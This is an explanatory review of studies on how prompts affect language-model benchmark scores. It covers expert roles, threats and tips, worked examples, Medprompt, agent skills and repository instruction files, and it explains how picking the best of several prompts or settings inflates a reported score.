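Guides from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all recommended giving the model a role, such as an expert tax analyst or a world-class programmer. The idea is that a model answers better when it imitates text by someone who knows the subject. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, December 2025) tested this on six models with GPQA Diamond and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. It compared a baseline with eight expert roles and three ignorant ones, again with 25 trials per question.

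Telling a model to act as an expert did not reliably raise its score on GPQA Diamond, even when it was given the role of a physics expert for physics questions. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert role, and there were nine significant losses. The sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved with five of the roles, including by 8.9 points as an engineering expert, but the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash did not improve.

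The only significant gain on GPQA Diamond came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up. It scored 9.8 points higher (p = 0.005). But the study made 66 comparisons with the baseline on that benchmark, and 66 independent comparisons with no real effects would have a better than one-in-four chance of producing at least one p-value that low.

Ignorant roles did more harm. All three lowered o4-mini's score on GPQA Diamond, and GPT-4o did worse when told it was a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. Expert roles could also lower scores when they didn't match the subject. With such roles, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.6 out of 25 trials per question, usually saying it lacked the relevant expertise. Those refusals lower a score but aren't evidence of what the model knows about science.

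Every condition in the test, including the baseline, used a system prompt that called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment measured what an expert role adds to mild praise. This limitation is unlikely to hide a large effect, and the system prompt matches normal practice with GPQA. Romanov and Niederer also cite a study of 2,410 MMLU questions that found no significant effect from expert roles.

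Their table contains one substantial gain, from an earlier study in which role-play prompting raised accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, from 53.5% to 63.8%. Writing out the steps helps with algebra, so the role may have worked by leading the model to explain its solution. If so, a model that already writes out its reasoning would gain little from the role.

### Threats, tips and encouragement

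Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has said that models tend to do better if you threaten them. In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (August 2025) tested eight threats, offers and other appeals on five models, using GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. They threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy, offered it tips of a thousand and a trillion dollars, and told it that the question was very important to their careers.

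None of these appeals had a consistent effect. On GPQA Diamond, 5 of the 40 comparisons with the baseline were statistically significant, all for two Gemini models, and the differences were small. The largest gain on MMLU-Pro, close to 10 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, came from a story in which the model needs money for its mother's cancer treatment and will earn a billion dollars for good work. The other models showed no comparable gain, so the researchers regard it as a quirk of that model.

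An appeal written as an email lowered scores most clearly. It warned that the model would be shut down unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. On MMLU-Pro, both Gemini models scored much lower because they often responded to the email and ignored the question.

Accuracy on individual questions rose by up to 36 points and fell by up to 35. This is weaker evidence of sensitivity than the 60-point differences in the group's first report, which used 100 trials per prompt. With only 25 trials per prompt, chance produces a difference of 28 points or more about one time in twenty on a question that a model gets right half the time. The study made thousands of comparisons, so chance would probably produce some 36-point swings even if the appeals had no effect.

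### Elimination, planning and self-checking

Some instructions are closer to a teacher's advice to a student, such as ruling out wrong options, making a plan first or checking the result. *From Canonical to Complex* (Geißler, Bien and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 prompts on 33 multiple-choice questions in undergraduate thermodynamics. The prompts included several forms of structured reasoning, elimination, an expert role, emotional appeals and a bare request to answer. GPT-4o answered each question three times with each prompt.

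Average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% across the 17 prompts. Each three-run average had a chance error of about 3 points, so even equally good prompts would have spread over roughly 10 points. The 18-point range suggests that some prompts really were worse on these questions, although it amounts to only six questions out of 33. Elimination prompts were among the worst. The minimal prompts did about as well as several structured reasoning prompts, and asking for an analysis before the answer brought no significant gain.

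The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of prompt. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 88% on the same 33 items with a one-line request to answer the question, 34 points above GPT-4o's best result across the 17 prompts. Geißler and colleagues suggest that long chains of reasoning give a model more chances to make a mistake, and that prompts do little to correct gaps in its scientific understanding.

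Asking for a plan first has worked somewhat better, at least with older models. Romanov and Niederer cite a method called Plan-and-Solve, which has the model write a plan before the solution. It raised average accuracy on six arithmetic datasets to 76.7%, from 70.4% with ordinary step-by-step prompting. The advantage doesn't seem to extend to questions that depend on knowledge. In Hebenstreit et al.'s test, GPT-4 scored 0.77 when it had to describe a plan first and 0.80 with "Let's think step by step", a difference well within the margin of error.

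Asking a model to check itself has given mixed results. GPT-4 scored 0.76 in that test when told to answer, criticize its answer and reconsider, but across the six models this prompt did no better on average than no instruction. It sometimes led models to give more than one answer, and the researchers did not score those responses. The studies that Romanov and Niederer review found that self-correction without outside tools either fails to improve GSM8K scores or lowers them. A model that rereads its work has no new information, so it can change a right answer as well as a wrong one.

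Self-checking can still help when the model has overlooked something in the prompt. Romanov and Niederer tested this on models from 2026, with ten trials per condition, in a task that required identifying a protocol. When the background material came before the task, Claude Opus 4.6 failed every trial, but it succeeded in nine of ten when also asked to reflect on its answer. Gemini 3.1 improved from three successes to ten, while ChatGPT-5.4 went only from one to three, a difference that could easily be chance. Putting the task before the background material also raised success from 0 to 100% without a request to reflect, so the self-check made up for a badly arranged prompt in this case.

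## Worked examples and written procedures

Unlike strategy instructions, solved examples and written procedures can give a model facts about the task. Their measured effects range from gains of more than 60 points on some agent tasks to large losses in competition mathematics. Much depends on whether they contain something the model lacks.

### Four things guidance can convey

Suppose a model receives years of flow measurements from river gauges and has to list the stations at risk of flooding. The table adds one sentence at a time to the model's prompt. The sentences are invented, but the task is simplified from one in *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing written procedures. A ten-year flood is a flow that a river has a one-in-ten chance of reaching in any given year.

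| Sentence added to the prompt | What it conveys | Mistake it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Write one station number per line. | Answer format | Giving a correct answer that the grading program can't read |
| "At risk" means that this week's peak exceeds the station's ten-year flood. | Meaning of the label | Using a different definition from the grader's |
| Estimate the ten-year flood from the highest flow of each past year. | Method | Comparing this week's peak with an ordinary day's flow |
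| The US Geological Survey fits a Log-Pearson Type III distribution to these yearly peaks. | Domain knowledge | Fitting the wrong curve and getting the wrong threshold |

A solved example can convey the format, the definition, the method, and the fact about the distribution all at once. The first two specify what the evaluator wants, and the other two help the model find the answer. Because the example can combine all four, a higher score doesn't show which of them the model needed.

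Examples probably produced some of their largest gains in older models by showing how a dataset defined its labels. Romanov and Niederer list a study in which examples raised a model's F1 score from 30% to 82% on extracting protein interactions from text. (F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its findings that are right.) In another study, 20 examples raised accuracy in classifying tissue samples from 40% to 90%. Both tasks depend on choices made by the people who build the datasets, such as what counts as an interaction or where one class ends and the next begins.

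Examples can also teach a recent model a new rule. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) uses a puzzle in which fruit words occupy positions on a graph and the model has to name the word two steps to the right. GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy when given 32 solved examples, with its reasoning switched off and a very short output limit.

### Medprompt

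The best-known system built around solved examples is Medprompt, which Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft described in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* The best medical scores at the time came from Med-PaLM 2, a Google model with extra training on medical questions. The Microsoft group wanted to know whether GPT-4 could beat it through prompting alone. Their main test was MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Medprompt works in five steps:

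1. Take a separate set of training questions with known answers and convert each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Have GPT-4 write its reasoning and an answer for each training question, and discard the question if the answer is wrong.
3. For each test question, find the five stored questions with the most similar embeddings and put them in the prompt, together with GPT-4's reasoning.
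4. Shuffle the test question's answer options and have GPT-4 reason and answer, five times in all.
5. Take the most common of the five answers.

GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA with Medprompt and 81.4% with five ordinary examples. Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%. When the researchers added Medprompt's components one at a time, written reasoning added the most, 3.4 points, while examples and voting over shuffled options added 2.2 points each. These figures depend on the order in which the components were added. Voting also isn't part of the preamble, so the examples account for only part of the total gain.

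The group had set aside a fifth of each benchmark until the method was final. Average accuracy was 91.3% on these unseen questions and 90.6% on the others, so the method was not overfitted to the questions used to develop it. Medprompt also added 7.3 points on average to GPT-4's zero-shot scores in law, accounting, nursing and other fields, about as much as in medicine.

GPT-4's own explanations made better examples than those clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2. With five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with its own explanations and 83.8% with the clinicians'. Its own were longer and more detailed, and the researchers suggest these explanations may have suited the model better. Medprompt also used an answer key to discard explanations that led to a wrong answer.

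### Reasoning models and solved examples

A year later, much of this prompting had become unnecessary. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on the same benchmarks. The model scored 96.0% on MedQA without any examples. Adding five examples significantly lowered its score over three runs, and on the other benchmarks examples mostly made no difference or lowered scores. Voting still improved scores on every benchmark.

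Memorized questions are unlikely to explain o1-preview's high scores, because it also got 98.2% on 275 questions from a Japanese medical exam held after its training data ended. It already reasoned before answering, so it did not need the part of Medprompt that had helped GPT-4 most. The researchers suspected that many of its remaining errors on MedQA came from faulty questions, which left examples almost no room to raise its score even though they could still lower it.

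Worked examples can change scores more on harder tests. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five small and medium-sized open reasoning models on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond. For each problem, they retrieved closely related problems with long, high-quality solutions by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. One solved example lowered accuracy on AIME by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three examples lowered it by up to 35. Three examples lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 4 to 8 points. Two of the models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the style should have been familiar.

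The models sometimes treated a similar problem as identical and copied its steps. In other cases, they applied the wrong idea from the example. In one problem, eight people must choose from sixteen chairs in a row so that nobody sits next to two others. The solved example dealt with pairs that must not be adjacent, and its useful idea was to list the forbidden patterns. The model instead reused the rule that no two people could sit together, and so solved a different problem.

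Accuracy partly recovered when Wang and colleagues removed the example after the model had reasoned but before it wrote its answer. They then had models compare the example with the new problem, write down which ideas carried over, and solve the new problem without seeing the example's solution. This method raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME from 34% to 48%. It raised o1-mini's score by only 2.7 points, less than one problem on a test of 30. These models can therefore still get useful ideas from examples, but putting the full solutions in the prompt was a poor way to convey them.

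### Labeling what teachers do

Examples have a different role when the right answer depends on a convention. In *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?*, Vanacore and Kizilcec (2025) had six models label what teachers were doing in transcripts of mathematics lessons. The six labels included "restating" (repeating a student's words) and "revoicing" (rephrasing them in academic language). A line could also have no label.

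The study measures agreement with expert coders by *Cohen's kappa*, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If a model and a human agree on 80% of lines and would agree on 60% by chance, κ is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The human coders had reached a κ above 0.90 with each other.

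Even the prompt without examples defined every label. The fullest prompt added all the examples from the human coders' manual, between 3 and 13 per label.

| Model | No examples | Three per label | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
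| o3 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The margins of error are under 0.02, so the gains for the Claude and Gemini models are not due to chance. Opus improved most on "keeping everyone together", where its κ rose from 0.13 to 0.47, while its κ on the other five labels changed by less than 0.1. The study describes this label as making sure that all students follow the discussion, a vague definition that could fit much of what teachers say. The examples seem to have clarified which statements the coders counted.

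The examples hardly changed GPT-5's overall agreement score (kappa), but it found 60% of the lines with this label, up from 11%. About two thirds of the lines it gave this label were false positives, which probably held down its kappa. Its average F1 score across labels rose from 0.53 to 0.59. An evaluator who looked only at kappa could wrongly conclude that GPT-5 doesn't learn from examples.

### Written procedures for agents

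Agents often receive procedures as *skills*. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or reference documents. The scaffold shows the model a short description of each skill, and the model selects which ones to open.

Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks from fields such as science, finance, office work and software. Each combination attempted every task three times with expert-written skills and three times without. A skill had to apply to a whole class of problems, and the benchmark's checks rejected skills that revealed expected outputs or copied commands from the solution. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, went from 51.5% to 67.3% in a scaffold called OpenHands.

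Instructions can raise scores sharply by supplying missing knowledge. In the flood task, models without the skill used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution, and only 1.9% of attempts succeeded. With the skill, which specified the Log-Pearson Type III distribution and the exact function calls, 68.5% succeeded. On another task, the models could load sales data but lacked the knowledge to create a pivot table, a type of summary table, in code. Instructions for the relevant software library raised success from 1.9% to 40.7%.

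Gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics and operations research (9.7 points). Software engineering gained 11.6 points. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to training data, which cover programming much better than specialized laboratory or security procedures.

The average gain of 16.6 points is higher than users should expect from an ordinary skill. The benchmark's reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter for quality. Some of the most effective skills also described file-format details that the hidden tests check, so part of the gain came from knowing the format. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tests less favorable conditions on 84 SkillsBench tasks. Performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide which skills to load, or to pick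 out the useful ones from a set with distractors.

Li and colleagues also tested whether models could write their own skills. In one session, the model studied the task and wrote a skill without solving it. In a second session, the model started fresh with only that skill.

| Model and scaffold | No skills | Self-written | Expert-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
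| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Bad advice caused some of these losses. For a task about a 3D scan, the model wrote that the measurements were in millimeters and included a script to convert them. In the second session, it ran the script without questioning it and got a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The expert's skill included a warning against this assumption.

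But poor content can't explain the whole drop. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers examined, the model never opened the skill it had written, so the advice could not have misled it. In Claude Code, the model sometimes used up its attempt writing the skill and never produced a solution. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a much smaller average loss of 1.3 points on an earlier version of SkillsBench. The two figures aren't directly comparable because later versions replaced some tasks and edited others, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) documents. Neither version showed a benefit from self-written skills.

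This seems to contradict Medprompt, in which GPT-4's explanations worked better than the experts'. The results may differ because Medprompt kept an explanation only if it led to the known answer, whereas SkillsBench did not test the model's advice before the second session relied on it.

### Instruction files in code repositories

More than 60,000 public software projects now include a file of instructions for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and companies that make these agents recommend having one. The file typically describes how the code is organized, which tools to use and how to run the tests. The scaffold puts it into the model's context at the start of every task.

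Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested these files in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* with four coding agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and an open Qwen model. They used two sets of tasks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks from popular projects without such files, so each agent wrote its own. CtxBench, a new set, has 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had already added a file.

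| Tasks | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 48.8% | 48.3% | – |
| CtxBench | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The table averages the success rates of the four agents. Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference compared with no file, although the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones. With the developers' files, the average success rate was 2.4 points higher than with no file (p = 0.21). That p-value corresponds to a margin of roughly ±4 points, so a real benefit of five or six points is still possible.

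The files had a clearer effect on cost. Model-written files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CtxBench, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. With Sonnet 4.5, for example, a SWE-bench Lite task cost $1.51 with a file and $1.30 without. However, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions earlier research on Codex agents that found savings in time and tokens.

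The agents followed the instruction files. They used the Python tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, and GPT-5.2 wrote about a fifth more reasoning on SWE-bench Lite. But the descriptions of the code did not help them reach the relevant files sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it searched for the instruction file and reread it when its text was already in the prompt.

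### Why skills helped more than repository files

The skills in SkillsBench contained procedures that models often got wrong, whereas much of a typical AGENTS.md repeats what an agent can learn by reading the project. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting all other documentation from the CtxBench projects. With the documentation in place, the three agents tested had averaged about 55% success both with and without a model-written file. After the deletion, model-written files raised their success by 2.7% on average. The gain is small enough to be chance, but it is consistent with the explanation, which predicts that a file that is redundant in a well-documented project can be useful in one with no documentation.

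Instructions can also create unnecessary work. When the researchers removed the advice about testing from model-written files, GPT-5.2's average cost per task fell from $0.47 to $0.37 on CtxBench and from $0.33 to $0.28 on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in accuracy on either. Running more tests may still be good practice in a real project.

Task selection exaggerates the contrast. SkillsBench favors tasks on which guidance makes a difference, while Gloaguen and colleagues did not select for this. SkillsBench's 11.6-point gain in software engineering is a fairer comparison with the repository files, though it also comes from selected tasks.

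Skills for programming can also do serious harm. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han and Zhang, 2026) tested individual skills on software tasks and found that only a few helped. The best raised scores by 17.7 points by supplying steps the agent would otherwise have left out. The worst lowered scores by 17.0 points because the agent followed the skill's template even where it conflicted with the task's instructions. SkillsBench has weaker evidence of harm. Success fell on 13 of its 87 tasks, but the largest drop, 7.4 points, amounts to four fewer successes in 54 attempts, which could easily be chance.

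Shorter guidance may work better, but the evidence is mixed. In SkillsBench, the longest skills added 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for short and medium-length ones. But only five tasks had skills that long, and those tasks may have differed from the rest in other ways. Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relationship between the length of a repository file and either success or cost.

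## Advice written for one benchmark and chosen by its score

The skills and repository files in those tests were written for broad categories of work. AI developers also write instructions for a single benchmark and disclose them in a footnote to the score. Scores may rise with such a prompt addendum because the model did better work, because the instructions closely matched one grader's rules, or by luck, if the developer tried many wordings and kept the one that scored highest.

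### Additions to two of Anthropic's tests

For SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to use tools "ideally more than 100 times" and to write its own tests before attempting the problem. Both are sensible habits for fixing bugs. Anthropic called these additions to the prompt minor and published only the score with them, 77.2%, so readers can't tell how much they changed the score.

In the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, the tested model is an agent that must follow a company's written policy, and a second language model plays the customer. Anthropic changed both models' prompts. For the airline and telecom tasks, it added advice about the agent's known failures to the policy. For the telecom tasks, it also added text to the simulated customer's prompt, because the customer sometimes ended the conversation incorrectly.

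The change to the simulated customer's prompt is easier to defend, since an agent shouldn't lose points for a fault in the simulation. But a rival model tested with the original prompt would still lose those points. Sonnet 4.5 scored 98.0% on the telecom tasks, and Anthropic did not publish a score under the standard prompts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a score of 80.84% on SWE-bench Verified without an addendum, averaged over 25 runs, and 81.4% with one. The addendum repeated the two sentences used for the earlier Sonnet 4.5 and added requests for root causes, thorough reasoning and attention to all edge cases.

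The gain is just under three tasks out of 500. If the second figure is also an average of 25 runs, and runs vary about as much as Bjarnason and colleagues found (a standard deviation of 1.5 points), the margin of error on the difference is about ±0.8 points. The gain is smaller than that, so the extra sentences may have had no effect.

Anthropic used the lower figure as its main result, although the higher one would have put Opus 4.6 just ahead of its predecessor, Opus 4.5 (80.9%), instead of just behind it. The same table lists Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2%, the score it got with the shorter addendum. The 3.6-point gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 therefore reflects a change of prompt as well as a change of model. If the addendum helped Sonnet about as much as it seems to have helped Opus, the gap understates Opus 4.6's lead by around half a point.

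### One coding benchmark, with and without advice

FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, is a set of 150 coding tasks based on real changes to open-source projects. It is meant to measure whether an agent's patch could be merged without human edits. Hidden tests check that the code works, but a patch also fails if it changes any file outside the scope of the task, even if the change is correct or helpful. An instruction can easily address this rule by telling the agent to change only files within the task's scope.

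Claude Fable 5.1 lost points under this rule. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, its code passed more of the correctness checks as it reasoned longer, but its overall score peaked at medium effort. At higher effort, it sometimes added a comment in a neighboring file or edited a page of documentation. An instruction to be brief and avoid unnecessary comments reduced these edits, but Anthropic still reported the scores from the official version of the test.

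OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark with an additional message, quoted in a footnote to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The message told the model to avoid unrelated cleanup, create new test files only when necessary and follow the project's conventions. It ended with "The goal is clean, mergeable code."

| Model | Added instructions | Extended set | Main set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 64.5% | 53.3% |
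| GPT-5.6 Sol | None noted | 60.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 63.6% | 50.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | 64.9% | 53.5% |

OpenAI states that it did not optimize the message for the benchmark and that similar text is part of the standing instructions in Codex, its coding product. Astra's score is therefore a reasonable guide to what Codex users can expect on such tasks. It is weaker evidence that Astra codes better than Fable 5.1, which received no warning about unrelated edits, or that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by as much as the table suggests. An instruction can suit a benchmark without being tuned to it, and this one warns against the same fault that Fable 5.1 lost points for.

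The gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 on the Extended set is also too small to mean much. With 150 pass-or-fail tasks, a score near 64% would have a margin of error of about ±8 points. This margin is only a rough guide because FrontierCode also grades code quality.

The footnotes to GPT-6 Astra also disclose a change of testing program, which involved no advice. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can learn to navigate unfamiliar environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on it in the benchmark organization's program and 99.9% in OpenAI's. The software developer Simon Willison explains that OpenAI's program preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

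An addendum can also affect tables published by other companies. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, Google's scores come from one attempt per question at default settings, averaged over several trials on smaller benchmarks. For rival models, Google uses the figures their developers published, unless it notes otherwise. If a developer got its figure with special instructions, Google's comparison includes the effect of those instructions.

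### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of that year's six within the contest's time limit. It scored 35 of 42 points, just enough for a gold medal. The contest's graders marked its proofs by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved the same five.

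*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the instructions for Google's model included "general hints and tips on how to approach IMO problems". The model also had access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and it could explore several solutions in parallel and combine them. Google had also trained it with new reinforcement learning methods on problem-solving and theorem-proving data.

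Luong and Lockhart give no score for the same model without the tips, so nobody can separate the effect of the tips from that of the training, the parallel search or the collection of solutions. The tips may have contributed nothing, or may have helped the model solve one problem it would otherwise have missed, which would have been enough to decide the medal.

Tests of a public model illustrate how much the rest of a setup can matter. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent mathematics competitions, gave the six problems to several models already available to the public, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the model wrote 32 solutions for each entry and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and MathArena collected four such entries. Going by the best of the four, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one problem and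 earned substantial partial credit on two others. The mathematician Emily Riehl gives a harsher account in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, writing that none of the public models produced a completely correct solution.

Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then got the same Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five of the six problems without further training, using a pipeline that had the model check its proofs for errors and revise them. Training therefore can't explain why it solved five problems in this setup and at most one in the other. But the prompts, the checking and the amount of computation all differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of advice either.

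Huang and Yang's result suggests that a Gemini model could solve five problems without Google's extra training or tips. The training and tips may still have made success more reliable, which mattered because Deep Think could submit only one solution per problem. Epoch AI also points out that Huang and Yang had not registered their method in advance. Registration would have ruled out that they tried several versions and reported the one that worked.

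Terence Tao, a mathematician and Olympiad gold medalist, argued that what an AI can do depends on how it is tested. He compared the AI systems to a team of students whose leader lets them work together, points them toward promising approaches and submits only their best solution. The students still write every proof, but a team that would miss a bronze medal under the normal rules might win gold this way. Riehl made a similar point about systems that generate many solutions and select one. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organization could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether people were involved.

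The argument concerns how well a medal predicts a model's later work under other conditions, perhaps without the tips, the collection of solutions or the long search. It doesn't make the proofs less correct.

Even a controlled test of the tips on these six problems would probably have shown little. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 on his difficulty scale and the sixth at 50. In May, Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30. Epoch AI argues that the five easier problems required no ability that AI systems hadn't already shown, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. No system solved all six, and a strong one could easily solve the other five with or without advice.

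The contest's problems were new, which gave it one advantage over most benchmarks. A developer who settled on tips beforehand could not have chosen them by how well they worked on those problems. On a public benchmark, a developer can try one wording after another and keep the one that scores highest.

### How choosing the best prompt inflates its score

Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good prompts and keeps the higher score, and chance makes each score either 3 points too high or 3 points too low. There are four equally likely combinations. In three of them, at least one score is too high, so the error in the kept score is +3. The error is −3 only when both scores are too low. The average error is (3 + 3 + 3 − 3)/4, or 1.5 points, even though neither measurement is biased.

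Testing more prompts makes the problem worse. Suppose 20 prompts are tested on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, and each has a true accuracy of 60% on the larger pool of similar questions. The standard error of each score is then 3.5 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 66.5%, which is 1.87 standard errors, or 6.5 points, above the true accuracy. There is also about a 40% chance that at least one of the 20 scores exceeds the true accuracy by more than its 95% margin of error.

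Real errors aren't independent, because every prompt faces the same questions. If the 198 questions happen to be easier than the larger pool, all 20 scores will be too high together. This shared error doesn't help any prompt win, so it has to be separated from the rest:

measured score = true accuracy + SE × (√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × E)

Z is the luck that all the prompts share, and E is the luck of one prompt. Each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The number ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two prompts, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Because Z is the same for every prompt, it can't affect which one comes first, and it averages out to zero. The winner is the prompt with the highest E, and the highest of 20 independent values of E averages 1.87. The expected excess of the best score is therefore

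√(1 − ρ) × 1.87 × SE

With a correlation of 0.7, this is √0.3 × 1.87 × 3.5, or about 3.6 points.

Repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified suggest that a correlation of 0.7 is realistic. For a setup that averages 63.5%, the standard error from all sources is about 2.15 points. The standard deviation between runs is typically 1.5 points, which implies a correlation of 1 − (1.5/2.15)², or roughly 0.5. The ten runs of this setup varied less, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.8. Scores from two different prompts should be somewhat less correlated than scores from two runs of one prompt, because each prompt may suit different questions.

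The table shows the expected excess, in points, for several numbers of equally good prompts on GPQA Diamond.

| Prompts tried | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 6.2 | 4.8 |

Going from one prompt to five inflates the chosen prompt's score more than going from 20 to 100, so even a casual search matters. A longer test reduces this inflation, but halving it takes four times as many questions.

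The calculation assumes that all the prompts are equally good, which is the worst case for this kind of error. If one prompt is truly ten points better than the others, it will usually get the highest score, and that score will be close to its true value. Searching for a better prompt can therefore both bring a real improvement and exaggerate it, and you can't tell from the score alone how much of the gain is real.

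Running each prompt several times also reduces the excess but may not remove it. If the prompts differed only through chance in the model's answers, ten runs of each would cut the 3.6-point excess to about 1.1. But prompts also differ in which questions they help, as the polite and commanding prompts in the Wharton test did. Repeated runs measure these differences more precisely on the 198 questions, yet a prompt can still score highest because this set happens to contain more of the questions it helps.

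### Choosing settings and choosing answers

Developers can also choose settings other than wording by their scores. For example, the scores in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra are the highest it got at any effort level. Suppose OpenAI had run five equally good effort levels once each on GPQA Diamond, where Astra scored 96.0%. With a correlation of 0.7 between the levels' scores, taking the best would add about 0.9 points, which is more than Astra's published lead of 0.7 points over Gemini 3.8 Flash on that test. The real effect is probably smaller, since effort levels usually differ in quality and developers often average several runs.

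A fixed rule avoids this problem. In its table for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported the model's score at maximum effort on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use. That score was 59.5%, third among the five models in the table. The model scored 62.7% at the lower "high" setting, which would have ranked first, but Anthropic put that result in a footnote.

Picking the best of several answers to one question doesn't create the same bias, as long as the system picks without the answer key. Anthropic also published a score of 82.0% for Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, from a setup that made several attempts at each task. The system discarded patches that broke the project's visible tests, and a scoring model chose among the rest. Neither step used the hidden tests that determine the result. The 82.0% is therefore a fair measure of a more expensive system, and a user could set up the same process for a new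 bug. But an evaluator who picks a prompt by its benchmark score uses the answer key, which a user with a new problem doesn't have.

### Testing the chosen prompt on new questions

The standard remedy is to split the questions at random into two sets before trying any prompts. The evaluator writes and compares prompts using the *development set*, and uses the *held-out test set* only to score the prompt that did best on the first.

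Splitting GPQA Diamond evenly leaves 99 questions in each part. Suppose again that the 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 60% and that their errors correlate at 0.7. The winner will average about 65% on the development set. This 5-point excess is larger than before because the set is smaller. On the held-out set, the same prompt will average 60%, because its luck on the development questions doesn't carry over to new ones. A prompt that is truly better than the rest would keep that advantage on the held-out set.

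Splitting the benchmark makes the final score less precise. A score on 99 questions has a margin of error of almost ±10 points, compared with ±7 for the full test. Moving questions from one part to the other makes either the choice of prompt or the final measurement less reliable. For small benchmarks, it may be better to develop the prompt on other questions of the same type and keep the whole benchmark for the final test.

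The held-out set also gives a fair test only once. If the evaluator sees a disappointing result, rewrites the prompt and tests again, the new prompt has been chosen partly by its held-out score. After 20 such rounds, the held-out set has become another development set. Nori and colleagues avoided this with Medprompt by not using their held-out questions until the method was final.
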